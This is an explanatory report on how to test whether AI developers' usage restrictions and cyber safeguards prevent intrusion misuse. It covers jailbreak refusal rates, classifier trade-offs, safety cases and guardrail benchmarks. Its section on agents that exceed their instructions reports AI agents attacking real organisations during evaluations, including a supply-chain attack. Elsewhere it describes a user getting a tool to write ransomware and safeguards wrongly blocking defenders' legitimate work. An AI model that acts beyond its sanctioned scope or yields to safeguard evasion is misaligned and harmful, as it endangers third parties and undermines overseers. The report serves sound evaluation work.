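# Verifying whether AI developers' usage restrictions prevent misuse of models for cyber intrusion

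## What developers forbid and why it is hard to check

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models publish usage policies, which set out what customers may and may not do with the models. Customers accept the policy when they sign up for the service or download the model. Usage policies commonly forbid cyber intrusion, which means gaining or extending access to a computer system without its owner's permission. Developers enforce these policies by training models to refuse prohibited requests, filtering requests and answers, checking the identity of some users, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that helps enforce the policy.

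It is hard to find out whether usage restrictions prevent misuse, even though anyone can look up the rules in a few minutes. The evidence would come from requests, refusals, closed accounts and break-ins, which take place on the developer's servers or inside a victim's network. Both the developer and the victim often have reasons to keep quiet about them.

### The same request from a criminal and a hired tester

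Many organisations pay penetration testers to break into their networks and find weak points before criminals do. The testers use much the same methods and tools as criminals. Suppose somebody asks a model to examine a login server for flaws and to write a program that proves one of them exploitable. This is ordinary paid work if the server's owner has hired the person, and a step in a crime otherwise. The request may be worded identically in both cases, and the model never sees the contract that gives the owner's permission. Asking the user does not help much, since a criminal will also claim to have permission.

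The usual term for this is dual use: something is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the act alone does not show the intent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has met the problem in live incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have taken up "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run an attack step by step. The authors of that software wrote it for red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat a system's defences in order to test them. (AI developers use the same word for tests of their own safeguards.)

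This is a problem for the checker as well as the developer, because answering a hacking question does not necessarily help an intruder, and refusing one may only turn away a defender.

### How developers enforce the ban

Developers enforce their restrictions in layers. In training, they teach the model to refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block or flag those that look forbidden. They often have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones pass. Trusted access programmes give vetted users, such as professional testers, a model with fewer cyber restrictions. Developers also monitor for patterns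 across many requests, but they have little data to examine under zero data retention, an arrangement in which they do not store a customer's requests and answers. Finally, they ban the accounts of customers caught by the other layers.

Most of this applies only when the model runs on computers the developer controls. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the only safeguards left are those built in through training, and a user with some skill can often remove those too.

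### What the strongest models can do without safeguards

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that makes it hard to dismiss unreliable safeguards as a minor problem. Until recently, sceptics could argue that the models were too weak to do serious damage on their own.

AISI measures autonomous hacking, in which an AI agent carries out many steps of an intrusion with little human direction. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from first access to a set goal. One earlier range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. However, the network was small and weakly defended, and its builders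 had deliberately left a route through it.

The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research zones, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The agents started without login credentials, and their one objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone. AISI gave them no hints on how to do this.

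| OpenAI model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. The "five hours" in headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI found the way the models attacked as striking as their success rate. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier ranges.

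Several conditions limit what this result shows. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders watched for the attack or responded to it, so the runs don't show whether the models could have gone unnoticed on a network with a security team. A misconfigured router also gave the agents more initial access to internal services than AISI had planned. AISI treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold inside the network. This weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside, but much less as evidence about what an intruder can do once inside. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks starting outside and inside the network separately.

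Zorz also lists smaller caveats. The testers had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, the software patches dated from before September 2026, and the network had no cloud services and no real users. These conditions did not all make the task easier, since a small network also offers fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might each have improved it.

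OpenAI calls its most dangerous level of cyber capability "Critical". Under its definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy runs support that rating, particularly the part about new attacks.

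### Why the result gives no information about the safeguards

Very roughly, the chance that a criminal breaks into a network with the help of a given model is a product of two factors:

P(intrusion) = P(model cooperates) × P(intrusion succeeds, given that the model cooperates)

AISI estimated something like the factor on the right, for one network without defenders. Switching the safeguards off fixed the factor on the left at one. AISI would have counted 12 successes out of 12 whether OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra behind a perfect filter or with no filter at all, so the result is not evidence about whether the safeguards work.

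According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. This may well be true, but the range test is not evidence for or against it.

Filter failures now matter more. As long as the best available model failed on every attempt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, a user who got past the filters gained rather little against a network of this kind. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same user might gain a model that succeeds every time for the price of a hotel room.

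### Users who break the rules and agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents can also intrude without being asked to. AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. Its later investigation concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or suppliers it relies on). In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Similar incidents have occurred outside AISI. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

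The testers wanted a contained exercise and the agents went outside it, though to the victim this looks the same as misuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) separates usage policies, which govern what the user does, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Identity checks and account bans act on users, so they do little about an agent whose user meant no harm. A count of "AI hacking incidents" that combines misuse by users with cases like this one is a poor guide to whether the restrictions on users hold. Some cases surely fall in between, such as a customer who sets a vague goal and does not care how the agent reaches it.

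### Four questions that people often confuse

A developer's statement that it does not allow hacking can mean that a rule exists, that the developer enforces it, that the enforcement withstands determined attempts to evade it, or that fewer intrusions happen as a result. None of these guarantees the next. A developer might ban thousands of careless users but fail to stop one patient expert, or it might stop the expert, who then switches to another company's model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that wants to make one therefore needs separate evidence for each of these claims that it relies on.

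Checking whether a rule exists is easy, and Klyman's study is still useful for this. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and identified 127 distinct forbidden uses. All 30 policies banned illegal content, which covers criminal intrusion even where the policy doesn't mention hacking. Otherwise they differed widely. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6.

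The number of prohibitions in a policy is a bad measure of its strictness. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for other developers. One explanation Klyman offers is that open-weight developers often cannot enforce their policies against individual users, so an extra prohibition adds little burden for them.

Klyman found very little evidence of whether developers applied their rules. Among 14 developers that had supplied transparency reports, 10 disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Outsiders could not tell whether nobody had broken the rules, nobody had looked for violations, or Google had dealt with offenders under another policy. Social media companies, by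 contrast, regularly published details of how they enforced their terms. Klyman suspected that some AI firms issued policies as a kind of public relations, since an unenforced policy places no burden on them. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies, but not to enforce them.

Developers now publish much more. In June 2026, Kyla Guru, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein presented an analysis on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* site of a year's investigations into attackers who had used AI, sorted by a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The analysis is evidence that Anthropic looks for misuse, but it can't show what share of the misuse the company finds, because it covers only attackers who were caught.

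Adversarial testing checks whether enforcement holds up against people trying to get around it. The typical attack is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests and is more worrying because whoever finds it can reuse it. In 2024 Klyman pointed to many published bypasses and concluded that even developers who kept their models on their own servers probably could not enforce their policies in many cases. Outside researchers who wanted to check enforcement also took a risk, because none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from the rules.

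OpenAI has since reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the protection it gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, twenty attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the figure excludes other safeguards such as monitoring, which should detect somebody who fails nineteen times. However, a refusal rate on a fixed set of tests does not measure how well the model resists a person who keeps adapting.

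The effect on intrusions is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world without the restrictions. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Attack statistics measure uplift only loosely. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be right, because the first is about the exploitation of software flaws in general and the second is about the use of AI in attacks.

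Neither the earlier calm nor the later rise shows whether the developers' safeguards worked. The NCSC linked the attackers' lower costs to the new frameworks in combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models run beyond any developer's control, and the resellers sell access without authorisation. The NCSC added that the tools gave the typical attacker more speed, scale and persistence but no new capability. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even a flawless restriction on a leading closed model would delay wide access to its abilities by months rather than years.

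## Turning a usage policy into claims that can be tested

No test result could refute the sentence "we do not allow hacking". If a tester gets the model to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), the developer can reply that the rule still stands and the tester broke it. A claim becomes testable once it specifies the user, the act, the model version, how the request reaches the model, and the failure rate that would count as too high. Usage policies leave most of this open. That is not really a fault, because developers write them as terms for customers, but someone has to add these details before testing starts.

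### What three developers forbid

Anthropic (2025) added a section on compromising computers and networks to its usage policy, effective 15 September 2025. The current *Usage Policy* has applied since 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It prohibits customers from looking for or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, gaining unauthorised access, getting around logins or monitoring, and creating malware. Customers may do security research, testing and tool development on their own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or within the rules of a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws.

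OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has a single broad clause that forbids "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". The terms for Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, define cyber abuse more exactly, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work if the user means harm, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it. A tester can stage a missing or exceeded authorisation by writing a mock contract, but malicious intent is much harder to test because it is a state of mind.

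Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of other people's services. It has no explicit rule for authorised testing, but Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract asks a model for a malicious program to try against the client's defences. Anthropic's exception for authorised tool development seems to cover this request, while under OpenAI's definition it depends on whether the contract allows it. Under Google's policy, the tester needs an exception that Google may or may not grant. An evaluator who used one set of requests to count "violations" at all three companies would therefore be counting different things at each.

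Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, so even "no customer may do this" is too strong a reading of these policies.

### Anthropic's four categories for Claude Fable 5

Developers sometimes also publish what they want their filters to block, which is easier to test than the policy. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it described four categories of cyber request that the model's classifiers should distinguish.

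| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
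| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow; a block is probably an error |

Anthropic says it prohibits some acts because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly do a few of them, such as evading security software.

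A test could refute three of the rows. A usable answer is evidence against the classifiers in the top two rows, as is a block in the bottom row. The row for low-risk dual use is almost impossible to refute, since a filter that blocked 30% of such requests and one that blocked 70% would both fit the description. Anyone who wants to test it has to ask Anthropic for a specific block rate first.

The categories also cover some uses that the policy permits and omit some that it forbids. Anthropic's policy permits an authorised penetration test, but Fable 5's classifiers should block one regardless of who asks. Anthropic says a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the number of blocked requests does not measure misuse. The stricter rule is easier to check, because the tester does not need to know whether the user has a contract. The policy forbids gaining access through social engineering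 (tricking people), but Anthropic excludes social engineering from these classifiers when it involves no malware or other cyber element. A tester who examined only the cyber classifiers would miss such cases.

The boundary between high-risk dual use and low-risk requests can shift without any change at Anthropic. A request to find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find is high-risk dual use, but the same request becomes low-risk if other companies release models that find the flaw easily. The tester therefore has to record the date of the test set as well as the model version.

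The user and the route of access matter just as much. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes blocks on only two categories for those models, and customers cannot lift the block on prohibited use through the ordinary application form. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered vetted customers three levels of access. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only for organisations that have Daybreak Red, the higher of two approvals, and have switched Daybreak on for the request. So for a customer with that approval, "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to write exploits" might be true of a request with Daybreak off and false of the same request with it on.

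### Permission is a fact about the world

Whether a penetration tester may attack a server depends on who owns it, what the contract covers, whether the contract is still running, and whether the user is the person who signed it. The text of a request cannot prove any of this, and a pasted copy of the contract helps only if it is genuine. If the contract covers a company's website but not its payroll server, the tester can ask for help with either in the same words.

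According to *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), by the security company Irregular, users can also split harmful work into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a grey zone between abuse and innocent work. In one case, OpenAI found that a group developing malware had asked about topics such as browser extensions and cryptocurrency wallets, and that many of its requests could have come from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI closed the accounts and found no evidence that the model had given the group novel capabilities.

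Someone who only sends requests to a model can test whether the safeguard responds correctly to the evidence of permission it receives. Checking whether that evidence is true requires proof of identity and authority from outside the conversation.

### Deciding by the content of the request

A developer can avoid the problem by ignoring claims about permission and purpose, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy them, and delete the logs. The models refused the request that had an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, so this kind of filter mostly catches attackers who reveal their intent.

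To build the framework, security experts wrote requests ranging from benign to malicious and rated them by technical substance alone. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but that a sensible policy might treat differently, and refined the ratings until they found no more obvious cases. The final ratings cover five dimensions: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer demonstrates, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

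The attack contribution dimension has four levels, which the team illustrates with a request to scan a company's code. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

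A developer then combines the ratings into a rule. The strictest of three example rules allows a request only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues expect this rule to block many useful requests, and they don't recommend any particular rule. Only the most permissive rule allows a request that makes a meaningful contribution to a medium-risk attack, needs a few years' experience, has moderate defensive benefit and is quite uncommon.

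The framework appeals to a checker because the right answer no longer depends on anything hidden. Experts can rate a request, apply the rule to those ratings and see whether the model's decision matches. But the ratings depend on judgement. Linder and colleagues saw only minor disagreement about attack contribution, but call the ratings of legitimate frequency "highly subjective". They also did not measure how often a filter built on the framework would be wrong. Because they rate one request at a time, an attacker who splits the work into small pieces may get a harmless rating for each, so they regard the framework as necessary but not sufficient.

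The framework deliberately treats a hired security tester and a criminal the same way, so the developer has to decide whether it would rather risk refusing the tester or helping the criminal.

### Testing whether a guardrail respects permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), by contrast, varies only whether an action is permitted. It tests guardrails, meaning models or filters that review an AI agent's action before it runs. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 written scenarios about everyday actions such as refunds and software deployments. Each scenario places one action in four contexts, and the evidence permits the action in two of them. For example, a refund may be permitted while a delegation is active but forbidden after someone revokes the delegation. A guardrail that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of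 the cases wrong.

Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186. The team used 160 for the main test, half of them lawful, and compared eight guardrail configurations. The general model Qwen3.5-27B and the guardrail model GPT-OSS Safeguard got every case right. Qwen3Guard let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. This is as expected, because it checks for unsafe content rather than missing permission, and the wording of an action such as a refund is not unsafe.

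The benchmark also has 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that determine access rights from formal rules. The programs' outputs serve as the correct answers. Results varied more on the 1,215 requests in the test set.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
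| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B followed by Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the last wrong approval, along with 171 correct ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong approval could do. It could well be worthwhile for an agent that might break into a hospital's network.

The results also show that a test using only forbidden actions can fail to distinguish a broken safeguard from a working one. In one set-up, the team asked the small Qwen model for a structured review with reasons and evidence. This set-up stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 cases only because the software could not read the model's output and blocked the action by default. It allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions. When the team forced the model to use a readable format, it still stopped all 80 forbidden actions and allowed 71 of the lawful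 ones.

The benchmark contains no intrusions, and Jing and colleagues gave the guardrails evidence to weigh without asking them to detect forgeries. A good score therefore shows only that a guardrail uses the evidence it gets. Still, the design would carry over to hacking quite easily, since test cases could keep the attack the same and change the contract.

### Joining the claims into a safety case

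A safety case supplies the argument that connects separate test results to a conclusion about risk, which the results cannot establish by themselves. The Ministry of Defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires a safety case to address a given application in a given environment, which is much like requiring a claim to name the user and the route.

The simplest safety case is an argument that the model is incapable of causing the harm. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to write part of one for cyber attacks. After the Zero Energy runs, OpenAI could hardly use that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra. It would have to base its case on its safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by AISI researchers and others (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), does this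 for an imaginary developer.

The top claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular path. The evidence is capability tests, interpreted by experts.
- With the safeguards in place, the risk along that path stays below the threshold. The evidence is red-teaming, a model of attackers' behaviour, and a commitment to fix emerging problems within one month.
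- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available. The evidence is mostly the developer's own procedures.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about risk along the path, which needs supporting claims of its own. The test requests must resemble those of real attackers, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. Red team members must be more capable than the attackers, be paid well for success, and have no stake in the company. The model must also behave in the test as it does with customers.

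The red team's results consist of the time each member spent evading safeguards and the number of harmful requests the model then fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues convert this into risk with a formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to put in, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

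The formula represents safeguards as time added to an attack. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model would need 20 days to send 200 requests, at ten a day. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days for the same chance of success. This lowers the risk a lot if most attackers give up after a month. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use in an afternoon, the safeguards add almost no delay and barely reduce the risk.

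Several parts of this argument are weak. It relies mainly on expert judgement for the claim that there is only one dangerous path, for the choice of test requests, and for nearly every number in the formula. The team calls the formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though it thinks an uncertain model is generally better than none. Erring on the side of caution in every estimate may also lead the developer to restrict a model that is safe enough.

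The assumptions about attackers fit cyber intrusion particularly badly. The example from Clymer and colleagues concerns novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks for an attempt. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month to respond was enough. But in a month, GPT-6.2 Astra could make more than forty typical runs on the Zero Energy range, one after another. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with harms that need few requests or happen quickly, and they leave the fast ones as an open problem. The dangerous attackers are also not mainly novices. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of cyber attacks, often by highly capable groups, causes a disproportionate share of the damage.

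One part of the method does suit hacking. There are too many kinds of attack to test them all, so the developer can choose a malware task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If skilled testers cannot get the model to help with that task, they probably cannot get it to help with others in the category.

### From one policy sentence to five claims

For example, Anthropic could base the claims below on its rule against exploiting flaws without the owner's authorisation. The thresholds are illustrative.

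| User | Act | Model and route | Failure rate that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer without vetted access | Asks plainly for a working exploit | Claude Fable 5, directly from Anthropic | More than 1 in 100 requests produce one |
| Skilled tester with a week of paid time | Tries to jailbreak the model into writing exploits | Claude Fable 5, directly from Anthropic | More than 1 in 10 testers succeed on half of a secret set of tasks |
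| Customer without vetted access | Asks for help to fix a known flaw | Claude Fable 5, directly from Anthropic | The classifiers block more than 5 in 100 requests |
| Vetted penetration tester | Directs an agent at one machine inside the written scope and one outside it | Claude Opus 5.5, with reduced restrictions | The agent attacks more than 1 in 100 machines outside the scope, or refuses more than 5 in 100 inside it |
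| Customer without vetted access | Asks for exploits fifty times in a day | Claude Fable 5, through a cloud platform | More than 1 in 10 such accounts still work a day later |

The tester has to check the claims about plain requests for exploits and about fixing known flaws on the same version in the same week. Otherwise the developer could pass the first with a version that blocks everything and the second with one that blocks nothing. Neither claim includes a condition about permission, because Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit writing for everybody. Permission does matter for Opus 5.5, and the claim about the vetted tester borrows the paired design of Jing and colleagues. Anthropic may not want to make that claim. It says that its usage policy "still applies in full" after approval, but this makes the customer responsible for staying within scope. A test of the agent would show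 whether the model helps to enforce that limit.

The developer should set the thresholds before the test, since after measuring a 3% failure rate it may be tempted to call 3% acceptable. The threshold also determines how much testing the claim needs. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, a run of 20 independent requests would still show no failures about 82% of the time, but a run of 300 would show none only about 5% of the time. 300 clean results are therefore decent evidence that the rate is lower, at least for requests like those in the test.

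Outsiders need permission to run these tests. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and OpenAI forbids circumventing its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic does, however, invite security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The submissions may well include examples of safeguards failing, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting the jailbreak attempts that did not work.

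## Testing whether forbidden requests are blocked

A tester can send a model forbidden requests and count how many it answers. A low count may mean that all the safeguards work, or that one works and hides the failure of the rest. Knowing which safeguard stopped each request helps distinguish these cases.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this path. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model, and this one covers Sol, the strongest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Suppose a user without trusted access asks Sol to combine several software flaws into one working attack.

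A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, without judging whether it is harmful. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Sol itself may also refuse, because OpenAI trained it to. If Sol starts to answer, further classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it produces text. When these resemble patterns that tend to precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. A tester should keep any text that arrived before the pause, since a partial answer may already help an attacker.

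More layers do not always add much protection. OpenAI tested this monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Checks on the user's requests flagged 74.9% of high-risk cyber activity, checks on the model's answers flagged 79.8%, and the whole system flagged 80.6%. If the system flags a case whenever either check does, it would have flagged about 95% had the two checks made their mistakes independently. The two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases.

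SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology of why each layer needs its own test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of the model before its release in November 2026. In a test about evading biological screening, the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, so the model's own training contributed very little to the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. Cyber safeguards may behave differently, but testers can check them in the same way.

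Some developers let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. This complicates counting how many forbidden requests are blocked, because the tester may get an answer from a model that gives an attacker little help. The tester has to record which model wrote each answer and judge how much the answer adds to what an attacker could already do.

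### Misses and false alarms

A classifier's miss rate is the share of malicious requests that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The detection rate, which OpenAI calls recall, is 100% minus the miss rate.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that detects 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would detect 99 malicious requests and block 9,999 harmless ones.

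| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 1%, are real. If every request came from a different account, a developer that closed an account after every alarm would close about a hundred honest accounts for each malicious one. But if the same classifier were tested on a set of half malicious and half harmless requests, 99% of its alarms would be real. We can therefore learn very little from the share of correct alarms in a test unless we also know how common attacks are in real traffic, and outsiders generally don't.

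This is a good reason to use a second, slower check. Suppose the safety reasoner confirms 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. About 94 malicious requests and 200 harmless ones would stay blocked, so nearly a third of the final blocks would be correct. However, the second check would let through five attacks that the first had flagged.

OpenAI's 80.6% recall is harder to interpret than the 99% in the example. The test set contained borderline cases from real use, conversations from OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic examples. The monitor missed about one in five of the cases it should have caught, but the share missed in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. OpenAI also published the recall without a matching false positive rate, and developers can raise a monitor's recall to any level by making it block more requests, including legitimate ones.

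### What a larger safety margin costs

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks it. Lowering this threshold lets fewer attacks through, but it also blocks more legitimate requests unless the developer improves the classifier.

In the hypothetical case, suppose a wider margin raises detection from 99% to 99.9% and false positives from 1% to 5%. The classifier would then stop 0.9 more malicious requests on average and block 39,996 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 harmless requests for each extra malicious one. That may be justified if the malicious request would have helped someone shut down a hospital's network, but it isn't if the attacker just rephrases the request or switches to another model.

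Anthropic set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This shows that the safeguards became stricter, but not how much of the increase came from better detection of attacks, because "potentially harmful" activity may include a lot of legitimate security work.

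The average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If defenders sent 10,000 of the million requests in the example and all 9,999 false alarms were on their requests, the classifier would block nearly everything they sent, but the overall false positive rate would still be 1%. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for security professionals, measured on requests from their actual work.

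### Wrongful blocks on defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real, and 7.4% of cyber red-teaming tasks. With Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two approvals for security work, completion rose to 92% and 76.9%, respectively. The model could therefore do most of these tasks, but the ordinary safeguards stopped it.

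Whether these blocks count as false positives depends on the standard. OpenAI reserves some of this work for vetted users, so by its standard many of the blocks are correct, but a penetration tester with a signed contract would call them wrongful. Evaluators should state which standard they used, because the false positive rate for the same blocks could be nearly zero under one and nearly 100% under the other.

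Other blocks are clearly mistakes. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, including for defenders. It warned that its safety systems might also interrupt long-running agents and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives a user's account of such a block. In April 2026 Helton, who writes about red team work, asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers change code. The tool blocked the request as an apparent violation of the usage policy and suggested an older model if the refusals continued. A few days later Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work, though requests such as writing ransomware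 were supposed to remain blocked. Helton then got the tool to write ransomware.

This is one person's experience, and unusual settings for git hooks can interest attackers as well as defenders, so the block may have been within the classifier's intended margin. The ransomware is clearer evidence of a miss. Neither event shows how often such errors happen, and complaints are a poor way to estimate that, since users who give up or switch to another company's model may never complain.

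A refusal score can mislead when it is reported without a false positive rate. On a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, the small model GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

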